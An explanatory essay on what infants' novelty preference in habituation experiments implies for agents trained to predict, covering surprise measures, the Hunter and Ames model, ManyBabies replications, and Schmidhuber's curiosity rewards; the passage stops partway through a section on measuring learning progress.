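# What infant novelty preference implies for the drives of agents trained to predict

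## Looking time, prediction error and the question they raise

Infants tend to look longer at something new than at something they have seen many times, which psychologists call novelty preference. Since the late 1950s, when they first learned to time infants' looks reliably, psychologists have used this preference to find out what babies can see, remember and tell apart. Forest and Amso (2023), in *Neurodevelopment of Attention, Learning, and Memory Systems in Infancy*, note that much of developmental psychology relies on it. One common explanation is that infants learn by making predictions, and look away from a picture they have seen ten times because it leaves them little to learn. Engineers similarly train programs to predict their next observation, and some have built artificial agents that receive a numerical reward when their predictions are wrong.

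An infant sits on a parent's lap while a screen shows the same picture repeatedly. She looks at it for less time on later showings than on the first, and looks longer again when a different picture appears. A program receives frames from a camera and, before each frame arrives, assigns probabilities to what it might contain. Training then adjusts the program so that it would have given the actual frame a higher probability. If the frames keep repeating, its predictions soon become nearly perfect.

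The infant turns away from the repeated picture. If the program could steer the camera, it might turn toward new scenes, where there is more to learn, or toward a blank wall, which is easy to predict. It might also steer at random, since nothing so far connects its predictions to how it steers. This raises the question of whether learning by prediction leads a learner to seek new things, avoid them, or do neither.

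### How a habituation experiment works

Habituation is the decline in looking as a stimulus repeats, and dishabituation is the recovery of looking when a new stimulus follows. *Visual habituation in deaf and hearing infants* (Monroy, Shafto and colleagues, 2019) used a mostly standard procedure. Each infant sat on a caregiver's lap about five feet from a large screen. A silent video of a laughing baby drew the infant's eyes to the centre of the screen, and then a picture of a colourful, unfamiliar object appeared. It stayed until the infant looked away for more than one second or 20 seconds had passed. An experimenter in another room, who did not know which picture was showing, watched the infant through a hidden camera and pressed a key whenever the infant looked at it. Each presentation of a picture is a trial, and looking time is the number of seconds the infant looks at the picture during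 a trial.

The mean looking time over the first three trials served as a baseline. An infant counted as habituated once the mean of any three consecutive trials fell to half the baseline or less. The analysis excluded infants who had not habituated after 18 trials. The test followed immediately, with four trials of an object the infant had never seen mixed with ten trials of the old one. Half the infants saw the new object first and half saw the old one first, because looking can rebound on its own after a run of short looks. The infants also saw an unrelated animation before and after the session. Tired infants should have looked less at the animation the second time, but on average the infants did not.

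The 23 infants with typical hearing needed about seven trials to habituate. In the test, they looked at the new object for 5.6 seconds per trial and at the old one for 4.2. The 23 deaf infants needed eight or nine trials to habituate, then showed the same preference, looking at the new object for 7.8 seconds and at the old one for 5.9. These differences are modest, and they come from the infants who completed the experiment. The team tested 40 hearing infants but excluded 17, mostly because they did not finish.

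Laboratories vary the procedure. Many end a trial once the infant has looked away for two seconds. Some give every infant the same amount of exposure, which psychologists call familiarisation. For example, in *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults*, Raz, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed an animated animal for five seconds at a time, up to nine times, and measured looking only on the test trial that followed.

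Aslin (2007), in *What's in a look?*, argues that if looking recovers for a changed stimulus but not for an unchanged one, the infant must have told the two apart and kept some memory of the first. But an infant who looks equally at both may see the difference and have no preference. The duration of a look also doesn't reveal its cause. Aslin imagines a newly elected governor giving a victory speech. Her husband and a member of the opposing party watch her face for the same length of time, he to share her joy and the opponent to pick up something useful for the next election. An infant's look can likewise mix active study with blank staring. Some infants even look longer at the old stimulus after meeting the criterion for habituation, a familiarity preference that boredom alone cannot explain.

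An event can look new without being unexpected. A ball rolling along a platform of a new shape is new but ordinary, while a ball that rolls off the end and hangs in the air breaks an expectation. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) separated the responses to these two kinds of event across 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at a visually new but ordinary event than at the last repetition of the old one, and a further 2.1 seconds longer at an event that broke a physical or psychological expectation. Infants who habituated faster showed a larger increase in looking at the new but ordinary events, but their speed did not predict how long they looked at the unexpected ones. Some of the second effect may come from selective publication, though it stays above zero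 after one correction cuts it from 0.29 to 0.17 standard deviations. So "surprise" in an infant probably covers at least two processes, and a model that predicts the next image may capture only one of them.

### Five quantities and one coin

The word "surprise" also has many meanings in theory. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical ones. Most of the argument about infants and machines needs only a few quantities, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten can show how they differ.

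Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to an event before it happened:

$$S(y) = -\log_2 P(y)$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. For a model that assigns the coin's true probabilities, heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails 3.3 bits.

Entropy is the surprisal a model should expect on average:

$$H = -\sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

For this coin it is 0.47 bits. No amount of learning brings the average surprisal below that figure, because the rest is chance.

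Prediction error is the gap between a predicted value and the observed one:

$$e = y - \hat{y}$$

If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the model predicts the average, 0.9, then tails gives an error of −0.9, or 0.81 when squared. Modirshanechi and colleagues distinguish this from surprisal because error depends on how far the outcome is from the single value predicted, while surprisal depends on the probability the model gave that outcome. Two forecasters who both predict 20 degrees make the same error on a day of 25 degrees, but the one who was nearly certain of 20 has the higher surprisal. Engineers often use "prediction error" for either, which does little harm when the model assumes bell-shaped noise of a fixed width, because surprisal then increases linearly with the squared error.

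Information gain is how far an observation changes a learner's beliefs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability of each hypothesis $h$ after the observation with its probability before:

$$IG(y) = \sum_h P(h \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(h \mid y)}{P(h)}$$

A learner can gain information only if it has something to find out. Consider a learner that knows a coin favours one side nine times in ten, but thinks either side is equally likely to be the favourite. After one flip comes up heads, its probability that the coin favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9, an information gain of 0.53 bits. The surprisal of that flip was 1 bit, because heads and tails had seemed equally likely. The other 0.47 bits are the coin's entropy, which comes from the randomness of the flip and gives the learner no information about which side the coin favours.

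If the learner has become certain that the coin favours heads and it then lands tails, surprisal rises to 3.3 bits but information gain is zero. The flip is more surprising than the first one was, yet the learner learns nothing from it. Much of the disagreement about what attracts infants, and about what machines should seek, is about cases like this one.

Published figures for information gain are not always comparable. *Novelty or Surprise?* calls the quantity Bayesian surprise, after work by Itti and Baldi. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) uses the same name but runs the comparison in the opposite direction, from the old beliefs to the new ones, which gives 0.74 bits for the first coin flip instead of 0.53. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* compares the learner's predictions for the next event, not its hypotheses about hidden causes.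 An ideal learner in that study starts with equal odds on four screen locations. Its first sight of the target raises the probability of that location to 40 per cent and lowers the others to 20 per cent each, a gain of 0.08 bits.

A learner deciding where to look doesn't yet know the gain, but it can compute the expected gain by averaging over what it might see. For the unfamiliar coin, the expected gain is again 0.53 bits, because heads and tails would be equally informative. In the model of Raz and colleagues, a simulated infant takes another glimpse of a picture when the expected gain is high relative to a fixed value for looking elsewhere, and tends to turn away when it is low.

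Learning progress is the rate at which predictions improve. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, describe robots that estimate it by subtracting the mean error they expect in the near future from their mean error in the recent past:

$$LP = \bar{e}_{\text{past}} - \bar{e}_{\text{future}}$$

A model that predicts 0.5 for every flip has a mean squared error of 0.25, which falls to 0.09 once it has learned the coin's bias. That is progress of 0.16, and the model makes no further progress after that. This calculation appeals to engineers because it needs only a record of errors and a forecast of future ones, not explicit beliefs.

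### Loss and reward

None of these quantities moves anything by itself. What matters is where an engineer puts it, and there are two places.

A loss is a number that training lowers by changing the model. For a program that predicts a sequence, the standard loss is its average surprisal:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss $L$, but it does not change the observations $y_t$. If the data contain a page of random digits, the loss on that page will be high, and the model cannot skip it.

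In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the agent receives after an action. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward over time. This total is usually a sum such as $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Reward therefore shapes what the agent does, and so what it observes. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own learning or predictions rather than from success at a task. Engineers can add it to a task reward or use it alone, as *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* explains.

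The same prediction error can be used to train a model and to choose an agent's actions, with opposite effects on the error. In one design that Oudeyer and colleagues review, one module learns to predict the results of the robot's actions, and training lowers its errors. Another module learns to forecast how large those errors will be, and the robot takes the action with the largest forecast error. A preference for novelty doesn't require a predictor, however. One of the rewards in *Incremental learning of skill collections based on intrinsic motivation* penalises an agent for arriving in states that resemble those it has already reached with the same skill.

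The claim that a system tries to reduce prediction error is about its choices, and it needs separate evidence. It is easily confused with the fact that the system was trained to reduce prediction error, which describes only the training loss.

### Four systems that predict

Suppose each of the systems below is given a box with three buttons. One lights a steady green lamp, one flips the biased coin, and one plays a tune the system has not yet learned. The systems may contain identical predictive models, but they differ in what, if anything, chooses the button.

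When a predictor never acts, someone else takes the actions and training fits the model to the results. A language model is in this position while it learns to predict text from a fixed collection. It doesn't choose which text it sees at that stage, so the question of whether it prefers new text doesn't apply.

An agent that acts to lower its prediction error can either improve its model or seek out observations that are easier to predict. If it considers only the next press, it chooses the green lamp. This leads to the dark-room problem, the objection that such an agent should find a place where nothing happens and stay there.

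By contrast, an agent with an intrinsic reward for prediction error or for learning progress seeks novelty because its designers built that attraction in. If it is rewarded for error, it ends up at the coin, which it never stops mispredicting. This is the noisy-TV problem, in which random noise holds an agent indefinitely. If it is rewarded for progress, it plays the tune until it has learned it. In both cases, the agent's preference for novelty is evidence about the reward its designers chose, and provides little evidence about what training to predict would produce without that reward.

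The remaining system is a predictor that engineers later train by reinforcement on tasks, as they do with the language models that now work as agents. Neither the loss nor the reward need include a term for novelty. The agent will learn to play the tune first if the tasks reward naming it, but it has no obvious reason to explore if they never reward finding anything out. This case is the hardest to judge from the design alone, because any interest in new information would have to arise as a by-product of training.

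A prediction-trained agent, then, is any system that acts and whose model learned, wholly or at first, by predicting its observations. This definition covers all of these except the predictor that never acts, and it may cover infants too. But engineers know a program's loss and reward and have to find out how it will behave, while psychologists see how an infant behaves and have to guess what, if anything, acts as the reward. Infants' novelty preference is consistent with both a built-in reward for learning and a habit of exploring that has brought other benefits. Even the Goldilocks effect, in which infants are least likely to look away from events of intermediate surprisal, does not by itself show which explanation is right.

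An infant or a program has a drive toward novelty if it consistently chooses something new over something familiar when other advantages are equal, and keeps doing so when the particular objects change. The term doesn't imply any experience, such as boredom with the old picture or pleasure at the new one. A single long look or button press isn't enough to establish a drive. When training produces a stable tendency to seek information, that tendency is an exploratory goal. An agent with such a goal may seek information because it helps with something else, in which case the seeking should fade once the information stops being useful, or it may keep seeking information even after that.

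## 1964–2002: Infants tire of the familiar, and sometimes prefer it

In 1964 the psychologist Robert Fantz published one of the first demonstrations of novelty preference. He showed infants between 6 and 25 weeks old ten pairs of photographs, side by side, for a minute each. One photograph was the same in every pair, and the other was always new. Infants older than about two months looked less and less at the repeated photograph relative to the new ones. The youngest infants showed no such decline.

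Showing the photographs in pairs made tiredness an unlikely explanation, because a tired infant should lose interest in both. The age limit is less certain. Mather (2013), in *Novelty, attention, and challenges for developmental psychology*, cites later evidence that even newborns habituate and then turn to something new, so Fantz's youngest infants may only have needed more time. Fantz's design was also poorly suited to detecting a brief preference for the familiar photograph, because the infants had already had a full minute to study it by the second pair.

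### Sokolov's comparator and Berlyne's inverted U

Infant researchers adopted their explanation from the Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov, who studied the orienting reflex, the turn of the head and the changes in heart rate and skin conductance that follow an unexpected event. The reflex weakens as the event repeats. Sokolov proposed that the nervous system builds a model of the repeated stimulus, including its timing, and compares each new input with that model. In his account, a mismatch triggers the reflex, which is suppressed when the input matches the model.

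Sensory fatigue does not easily explain two of his observations. After someone has habituated to a tone, a quieter tone can bring the reflex back, although it stimulates the ear less. If the tone stops early, the reflex can appear during the silence that replaces the rest of it. The only thing to react to in that silence is its difference from what usually happens, so the reflex seems to follow prediction error.

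The comparator account applies to infants as follows. At the first showing, the infant has no model of the picture, so the mismatch is large and she keeps looking. Looking improves the model, so at each later showing the mismatch disappears sooner and she looks for less time. A different picture doesn't fit the model, so she looks longer again. *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface* (2026) lists much the same premises behind today's studies of visual preference, but separates the first turn of the eyes, which may be a reflex, from the length of the look, which also depends on the stimulus's complexity and context. Sokolov's account fits the first turn better than it fits a look of 20 seconds.

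Psychologists had long explained behaviour by needs such as hunger and thirst, which left curiosity without an obvious purpose. In *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity* (1960) and later work, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne treated novelty and complexity as sources of arousal, and argued that people and animals prefer a moderate amount. By his account, the newest thing in view is not always the most attractive, which it would be if mismatch alone drove looking. Interest forms an inverted U when plotted against novelty or complexity. It is low for a blank card, higher for a picture with some detail, and low again for a pattern too dense to make sense of.

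Other psychologists proposed versions of the same idea between the 1950s and the 1970s. In the version Mather describes, interest depends on the discrepancy between the stimulus and the observer's representation of it, and complexity determines how much learning it takes to remove that discrepancy. A familiar picture can therefore be more attractive than a new one. A complex picture may be too discrepant at first to hold an infant's interest. After a few showings, its discrepancy is closer to the optimum than that of a new, equally complex picture. With more showings, the first picture becomes too familiar, and the new one becomes more attractive.

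### Hunter and Ames: from the familiar to the novel

By the early 1980s, several experiments had found this pattern. The first study in *Familiarity and novelty preferences in infant recognition memory* (Rose, Gottfried and colleagues, 1982) tested memory for shapes in 84 infants aged 3.5, 4.5 and 6.5 months. The researchers varied how long groups of infants saw a stimulus before it appeared next to a new one. According to Mather's summary, the 3.5- and 6.5-month-olds preferred the familiar stimulus after shorter exposures and the new one after longer exposures. Hunter, Ames and Koopman (1983) found the same shift with toys in 8- and 12-month-olds.

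Michael Hunter and Elinor Ames turned these results into a general model in 1988. An infant who has seen neither of two stimuli has no preference between them. After some exposure to one, she looks longer at it because she has not finished taking it in. As she finishes, this preference weakens until she looks equally at both, and then she looks longer at the new one.

Older infants process a stimulus faster, so they reach the novelty preference after less exposure. Harder stimuli take longer to process, which delays the preference. After ten seconds with a picture, a four-month-old might still be processing it and prefer to keep looking at it, while a one-year-old might have finished and prefer a new one. Similarly, an infant who prefers something new after ten seconds with a plain shape might still prefer the familiar shape after ten seconds with an intricate one.

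An infant in this model looks equally at the two stimuli before she has learned anything and again halfway through the shift, so equal looking can't show that she has failed to learn.

Most early studies compared separate groups of infants, each with a different amount of exposure. Roder, Bushnell and Sasseville (2000) followed individual 4.5-month-olds and found that their preferences moved from the familiar to the novel as exposure increased. This is stronger evidence, because infants learn at different rates and a group average can hide the change. If one infant prefers the familiar picture until its second showing and another until its sixth, then at the fourth showing the first infant prefers the novel picture and the second still prefers the familiar one, so their average may show no preference.

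Infants' preference can also reverse as a memory fades. Bahrick and Pickens (1995) familiarised three-month-olds with a moving object and tested them after various delays. After one minute the infants preferred a new stimulus, but after a month they preferred the familiar one. Courage and Howe (1998) reported a similar reversal at the same age. Bahrick and Pickens described four phases: infants prefer the novel stimulus while the memory is fresh, show no preference as it weakens, prefer the familiar stimulus when the memory is remote, and show no preference again once they can no longer retrieve it.

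The reversal suggests that an infant's preference depends on how well she currently remembers a stimulus. She looks longer at the familiar stimulus whether her memory of it is half-formed or half-forgotten. The reversal is also hard to reconcile with the idea that infants look longer at old pictures merely because they enjoy recognising them, since recognition should be easiest one minute after exposure, when they prefer the new picture.

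### Why early models gave only novelty preference

Sylvain Sirois and Denis Mareschal reviewed the formal models of habituation in 2002, in *Models of habituation in infancy*. Raz, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for familiarity preferences after limited exposure to visual concepts*, cite that review for the point that such models reproduce habituation and novelty preference but generally give no familiarity preference after brief exposure. A minimal version of Sokolov's comparator shows why. Let a network learn to reproduce a picture, and let each showing remove a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the error that remains. After $n$ showings the error is

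$$e_n = e_0(1-\alpha)^n$$

If looking time is proportional to error, then the infant's preference for a new picture of the same difficulty is proportional to the difference between the two errors:

$$e_0 - e_n = e_0\left[1-(1-\alpha)^n\right]$$

The novelty preference is zero before the first showing and positive after every later one. Changing the learning rate makes it grow faster or slower, but nothing makes it negative.

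If interest is an inverted U-shaped function of error, the result changes even though the network learns in the same way. Suppose the error $e$ starts at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, each showing removes 30 per cent of what remains, and interest is $4e(1-e)$, which peaks at an error of 0.5.

| Showings so far | Remaining error | Interest, if it peaks at an error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a new picture) | 0.90 | 0.36 |
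| 1 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The familiar picture is more interesting than a new one through the sixth showing and less interesting from the seventh, the shift that Hunter and Ames described. A learner that removes only 15 per cent of the error at each showing switches at the fourteenth, as their model would predict for a younger infant. If looking depended only on error, both learners would prefer the new picture from the start.

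Learning is the same under the comparator account and optimal-level theory, which differ only in how they link error to looking. In the comparator account, infants look longer as error increases. In optimal-level theory, looking peaks at an intermediate level of error, but, as Mather points out, the theory does little to explain why.

Some modellers tried to produce the early rise through sensitisation, a temporary increase in responding after a stimulus. In Groves and Thompson's 1970 dual-process theory, sensitisation works against habituation. If sensitisation is stronger at first, responses to a repeated stimulus rise before they fall. Infants sometimes look longer after the first showing than during it. *Reduced engagement with social stimuli in 6-month-old infants* found that about 60 per cent of 6-month-olds and half of 12-month-olds had their longest look at some point after the first.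 Sirois and Mareschal built a model of interacting systems in 2004, as did Schöner and Thelen in 2006. Mather writes that such models tentatively link familiarity preference to sensitisation, but she doubts the link. Sensitisation spreads to other stimuli, so it should also make a new picture next to the old one more attractive. It can explain why looking at a single picture peaks late, but not why infants would prefer that picture to another.

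Later models take other approaches. For example, *A Rational Information Gathering Account of Infant Habituation* (Karni, Mattar and colleagues, 2025) weights what an infant could still learn about a stimulus by how often she can expect to encounter it again.

### A model that can explain any result

Critics object that the Hunter and Ames model can explain almost any finding after the fact. The calculation above illustrates the problem, because its output depends on the starting error, the learning rate and the position of the peak. If the starting error is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the familiarity preference disappears and the new picture is more interesting after a single showing. Mather notes that the corresponding quantities are usually unknown in infants, so an experimenter who expected a familiarity preference and found none can say that the stimuli were too simple or that the infants learned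 too quickly.

Raz and colleagues give an example from a 2009 experiment by Johnson and others on visual rules. Eight-month-olds preferred novelty in one condition, 11-month-olds preferred familiarity in three, and four other conditions showed no significant difference. Taken alone, the ages don't fit the model, because older infants should be the first to prefer novelty. The experimenters afterwards attributed the pattern to a combination of harder rules and faster learning in the older infants. They may well be right, but they could have explained the opposite pattern just as easily.

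The difficulty also affects any experiment that uses these preferences to find out what infants know. *Distinguishing novelty and familiarity effects in infant preference procedures* (Houston-Price and Nakai, 2004) discussed how this complicates interpreting results. In *Uses and misuses of habituation and related preference paradigms*, Cohen (2004) replied that the trouble comes from experiments that only partly familiarise infants, so that nobody can predict which preference they will show.

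Raz and colleagues tested the prediction by stopping familiarisation early. They showed infants aged 7 to 10 months an animated animal between one and nine times, then showed either the same animal or a new one and measured how long the infant looked. Each infant went through six such blocks with different amounts of exposure. After eight or nine showings, infants looked at the new animal about twice as long as at the old one. After one, three or four showings, they had no reliable preference either way, even when those conditions were combined. In a separate experiment, 64 children aged three to five pressed a key to move on to the next picture. They looked longer at a new creature after seeing the old one just once.

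These results fit a learner that always prefers the more informative picture, and they count against the claim that brief exposure generally produces a familiarity preference. They don't show that the preference never occurs. Many of the experiments that found it showed the old and new stimuli side by side, whereas this one showed one animal at a time. Detecting a small familiarity preference would also require more infants.

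The task may matter more than the amount of exposure. Raz and colleagues cite two reviews of infants listening to speech. When the task was to pick out words in their native language, infants preferred the familiar throughout the first year. When it was to learn new words from the statistics of a stream of syllables, they preferred the novel from 4 to 11 months. Neither review found the change with age that Hunter and Ames's account implies, although differences in task difficulty could explain that.

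### The ManyBabies 5 test

ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, designed a larger test called *ManyBabies 5*. The project's team submitted its plan for review in January 2023, with predictions for exposure, age and complexity made before any data were collected. The team expected at least 40 laboratories to test about 32 infants each, for a minimum of 1,280 infants between 3 and 15 months old.

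In each trial, an infant sees one picture until she has looked at it for 5, 10 or 15 seconds in total. Laboratories that can't track looking as it happens may show the picture for a fixed time instead. The familiar picture then appears next to a new one for five seconds, and for another five with the sides swapped. The score is the new picture's share of the infant's looking at the pair. The pictures are either fractals or "fribbles", computer-generated figures with a body and attached parts. Simple fribbles have one attached part and complex ones have four. Simple fractals repeat their pattern 3 times and complex ones 9 times. Every infant is meant to see all 12 combinations of picture type, complexity and looking time, one per trial, for a total of about four and a half minutes of looking.

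The plan predicts that infants will prefer the new picture more strongly if they have had longer exposure, are older or see simpler pictures. A result in the opposite direction for any of these predictions would count against the model. This answers the objection that the model can explain anything, as long as the team doesn't explain away a failed prediction by saying the fribbles were too easy.

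An increase in novelty preference with exposure would not by itself confirm Hunter and Ames, because the comparator account also predicts an increase, and a faster one for quicker learners. Only Hunter and Ames predict that infants will give the new picture less than half their looking time after the shortest exposures. If infants give it 52 per cent after 5 seconds of exposure and 60 per cent after 15, novelty preference has increased, but there is still no familiarity preference to explain.

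The test could also miss a modest effect of exposure. In the team's simulations, the design detected an effect of 0.4 standard deviations 86 per cent of the time, but one of 0.3 only 63 per cent. The network's first project, on how infants respond to speech, found an average effect of 0.35.

ManyBabies 5 was originally due to finish collecting data in June 2024 and complete a paper by the end of that year, but it has run late. Lancaster University's project page dates the university's part from May 2025 to August 2026 and still lists the project as active. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

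### How reliable looking time is

Large collaborations have also raised doubts about looking time itself. In a well-known study, Marcus and colleagues (1999) played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables that followed a rule. In *ga ti ti*, for example, the second and third syllables match. They then played new syllables that kept the rule, as in *wo fe fe*, or broke it, as in *wo fe wo*. Fifteen of the 16 infants in the first experiment attended longer to the sequences that broke the rule, by an average of 40 per cent. Developmental psychologists took this as evidence that infants learn abstract rules.

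Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested the same idea with new syllables in 30 laboratories. They tested 839 infants between 5 and 12 months old and analysed data from 650. The infants looked for about the same time whether the sequence kept the rule or broke it, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence of no effect. Only one of the 31 samples showed any sign of rule learning. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, a closer replication by researchers at four Dutch universities, had already failed to reproduce the original result. In *Stability in Infant Rule-Learning* (2026), 74 infants took a rule-learning test twice. On average, they spent 49.9 per cent of their looking time on the sequences that broke the rule in the first test and 50.6 per cent in the second.

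These experiments tested rule learning, not novelty preference. An infant who never learned the rule has no reason to find a violation new, so equal looking is weak evidence of how she would respond to something she did recognise as new. The evidence for a simple preference for novelty is much better. Kunin and colleagues found it across 76 studies, and Raz and colleagues also found it after eight or nine showings.

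It seems likely that most of the infants in *ManyBabies 3* did not learn the rule from its procedure. A less likely explanation is that some learned it and preferred the familiar pattern while others preferred the violation, so that the two preferences cancelled out. An earlier review of 91 rule-learning studies found results ranging from large novelty preferences to large familiarity preferences, so this is possible. But if the infants were at different points in the sequence that Hunter and Ames described, the older ones should have leaned more toward the violation, and Visser and colleagues found no effect of age.

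McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, review the network's first decade and distinguish three properties of a measure. One is whether an effect holds up across laboratories. On average across 67 laboratories, infants preferred the sing-song speech that adults often use with babies, though a few laboratories found the reverse. Infants' preference for a helpful character over an unhelpful one did not hold up across 37 laboratories.

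Another question is whether the same infant gives a similar result when tested twice. Looking measures often do badly on this. Testing more infants makes the group average more precise, but it doesn't make one infant's score more consistent. McMillan and colleagues mention a follow-up that found no relation between infants' speech preference and their later vocabulary. With scores this inconsistent, it is hard to tell whether there is no relation or the measure is too noisy to reveal one.

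The last property is whether a longer look means what researchers think it means. Aslin illustrated this problem with the governor's speech. One remedy is to record brain activity or pupil size along with looking, as some ManyBabies 3 laboratories have begun to do.

Evidence for a drive toward novelty is therefore much stronger for infants as a group than for any one infant. Looking times averaged over many infants and many kinds of picture come close to showing such a drive, at least after long exposure. A single infant's looking times vary too much to show that her drive is stronger than another infant's, or to measure precisely how her interest changes as she learns.

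## 1991–2010: Machines rewarded for surprise or for learning

Unlike a psychologist timing an infant's looks, an engineer can choose a machine's reward and observe the resulting behavior. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began doing this at the Technical University of Munich in 1990, and in 1991 he published two proposals for a curious machine. One rewards the machine when its predictions fail, and the other rewards it when its predictions improve.

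Both proposals start from a machine in which a controller chooses actions and a world model learns to predict what the machine will observe next. Engineers had already built such machines, but they mostly trained the world model on random actions. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) points out that this wastes time, because random actions keep returning the machine to things the model already predicts well or has little prospect of predicting better.

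### Reward for error

The earlier proposal appeared in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). In its simplest form, the controller's reward at each step is the size of the model's error:

$$r_t = \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat{x}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the next observation and $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is the model's prediction of it. The reward draws the controller toward situations that the model predicts badly. As the model trains on those situations, its error shrinks, the reward shrinks with it, and the controller moves on. Schmidhuber called this boredom, and it works much like Sokolov's comparator.

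The scheme assumes that a large error will shrink with practice, an assumption that Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, later described as optimistic. To see where it fails, suppose an agent can watch any one of four channels, each of which shows a 0 or a 1 at every step:

- The constant channel always shows 1.
- The learnable channel repeats a short pattern: 0, 0, 1, 1.
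- The coin channel shows the flips of a fair coin.
- The hard channel follows a rule that is too complicated for the agent's present model.

Before each digit appears, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1. Before it has learned anything, it predicts 0.5, so its squared error starts at 0.25 on all four channels. On the constant channel the error soon falls to 0, and on the learnable channel it falls to 0 more slowly. On the coin channel, 0.5 is the best possible prediction, so the error stays at 0.25 forever. The error also stays there on the hard channel, at least until the agent has a better model.

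An agent that always picks the channel with the largest error leaves the learnable pattern as soon as it starts to learn it, because its error there falls to 0.24 while the error on the other channels stays at 0.25. It runs into the noisy-TV problem and ends up at the coin or the hard channel, where nothing it observes will reduce its reward.

A machine rewarded for surprise can also get stuck on events that aren't random. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine a robot that keeps running into a wall at dangerous speed because it can't predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot would need exact knowledge of the wall and of its own body to predict it. Without that knowledge, the bounce is as unpredictable to the robot as a coin toss.

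### Reward for improvement

Schmidhuber's second proposal adds a confidence module, which estimates how large the world model's error will be in a given situation. After each observation the machine updates both the world model and this estimate. If $C(i_t)$ is the expected error for situation and action $i_t$, the reward is the amount by which the update lowered it:

$$r_t = C_{\text{before}}(i_t) - C_{\text{after}}(i_t)$$

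The controller learns to maximise the total of these rewards over time, so it can take steps that earn little or no reward to reach a place where its predictions will improve. Once the module has learned to expect an error of 0.25 for the coin, another flip doesn't change that estimate, so the reward is zero.

Schmidhuber also described a version in which an extra network, instead of estimating error, learns to predict how training will change the world model's output. The size of the predicted change is the reward. Heads raises the model's prediction for the coin and tails lowers it by the same amount, so the extra network learns to predict no change on average.

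He tested the second proposal in a simulated world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed fixed rules. On the reactions that could be learned, the curious system's error fell at best ten times faster than that of a system exploring at random. The experiment included no agent rewarded for error, so the claim that improvement is the better reward rested on the argument about noise.

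The table compares three simple agents on the four channels. Each agent has already sampled every channel a little, reducing its error to 0 on the constant channel and 0.20 on the learnable one. From then on, each agent learns only about the channel it watches.

| Agent | Early choice | Late choice |
|---|---|---|
| Error minimiser (picks the lowest error) | Constant channel, error 0 | Constant channel; error on the learnable pattern is still 0.20 |
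| Error maximiser (picks the highest error) | Coin or hard channel, error 0.25 | Coin or hard channel; error on the learnable pattern is still 0.20 |
| Progress maximiser (picks the fastest-falling error) | Learnable pattern, error 0.20 and falling | No preference, because no error is falling |

Only the progress maximiser learns the pattern, and it never spends long on the coin. After learning the pattern, it has nothing left to do until it becomes able to learn the hard channel, perhaps because its model has gained more memory. If its error on that channel starts to fall, it will stay there and learn the rule.

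### Progress counted in bits

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, extended the idea from the next observation to everything the agent has ever observed. The agent stores its whole history and keeps looking for a shorter description of it. A good predictor helps, because a compressor can give short codes to the events it expects. The reward is the number of bits saved when the compressor improves:

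$$r_{t+1} = L(p_t, h_{t+1}) - L(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

Here $h_{t+1}$ is the history so far, $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ are the old and new compressors, and $L$ is the length of the description each one produces. Both compressors must compress the same history, because otherwise the agent could collect a reward by moving on to simpler data.

Suppose the agent has recorded 1,000 digits from the learnable channel. Before it finds the pattern, the record takes 1,000 bits. Afterwards the agent can store just the pattern and the number of digits, in perhaps 50 bits, so it earns a one-time reward of 950 bits. A record of 1,000 coin flips takes about 1,000 bits however long the agent studies it. Schmidhuber makes the same point with an agent sitting in the dark, which can compress its observations almost completely, and an agent facing a screen of white noise, which can't compress them at all. Both find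 their observations boring because neither can improve its compression.

This is also why he rejects surprisal as a measure of interest. White noise has higher surprisal than almost anything else the agent could watch.

What counts as noise depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to any simple statistical method, such as counting how often each digit follows another, yet a short program computes them. An agent that found the program could compress a long record of the digits to almost nothing. No general method finds the shortest program for every record, so every real agent will be unable to tell some patterned data from chance.

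In 1995, Schmidhuber and two colleagues had rewarded an agent for information gain, which is closely related to compression progress. The 2008 paper applies compression progress much more widely, to music, jokes, scientific discovery and the appeal of faces. The support is mostly anecdotal, and includes drawings he made from simple geometric rules and his own grin in the mirror as he learned to juggle. He did propose a proper test, in which people would report how rewarding a task felt while their predictions improved at different rates.

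### Comparing like with like

The simplest measure of learning progress subtracts a robot's latest error from its error a moment earlier, so it can reward the robot for changing activity. An agent that watches the coin and then switches to the constant channel sees its error fall from 0.25 to 0, although it has learned nothing. It might well learn to switch back and forth between the channels to keep earning that reward.

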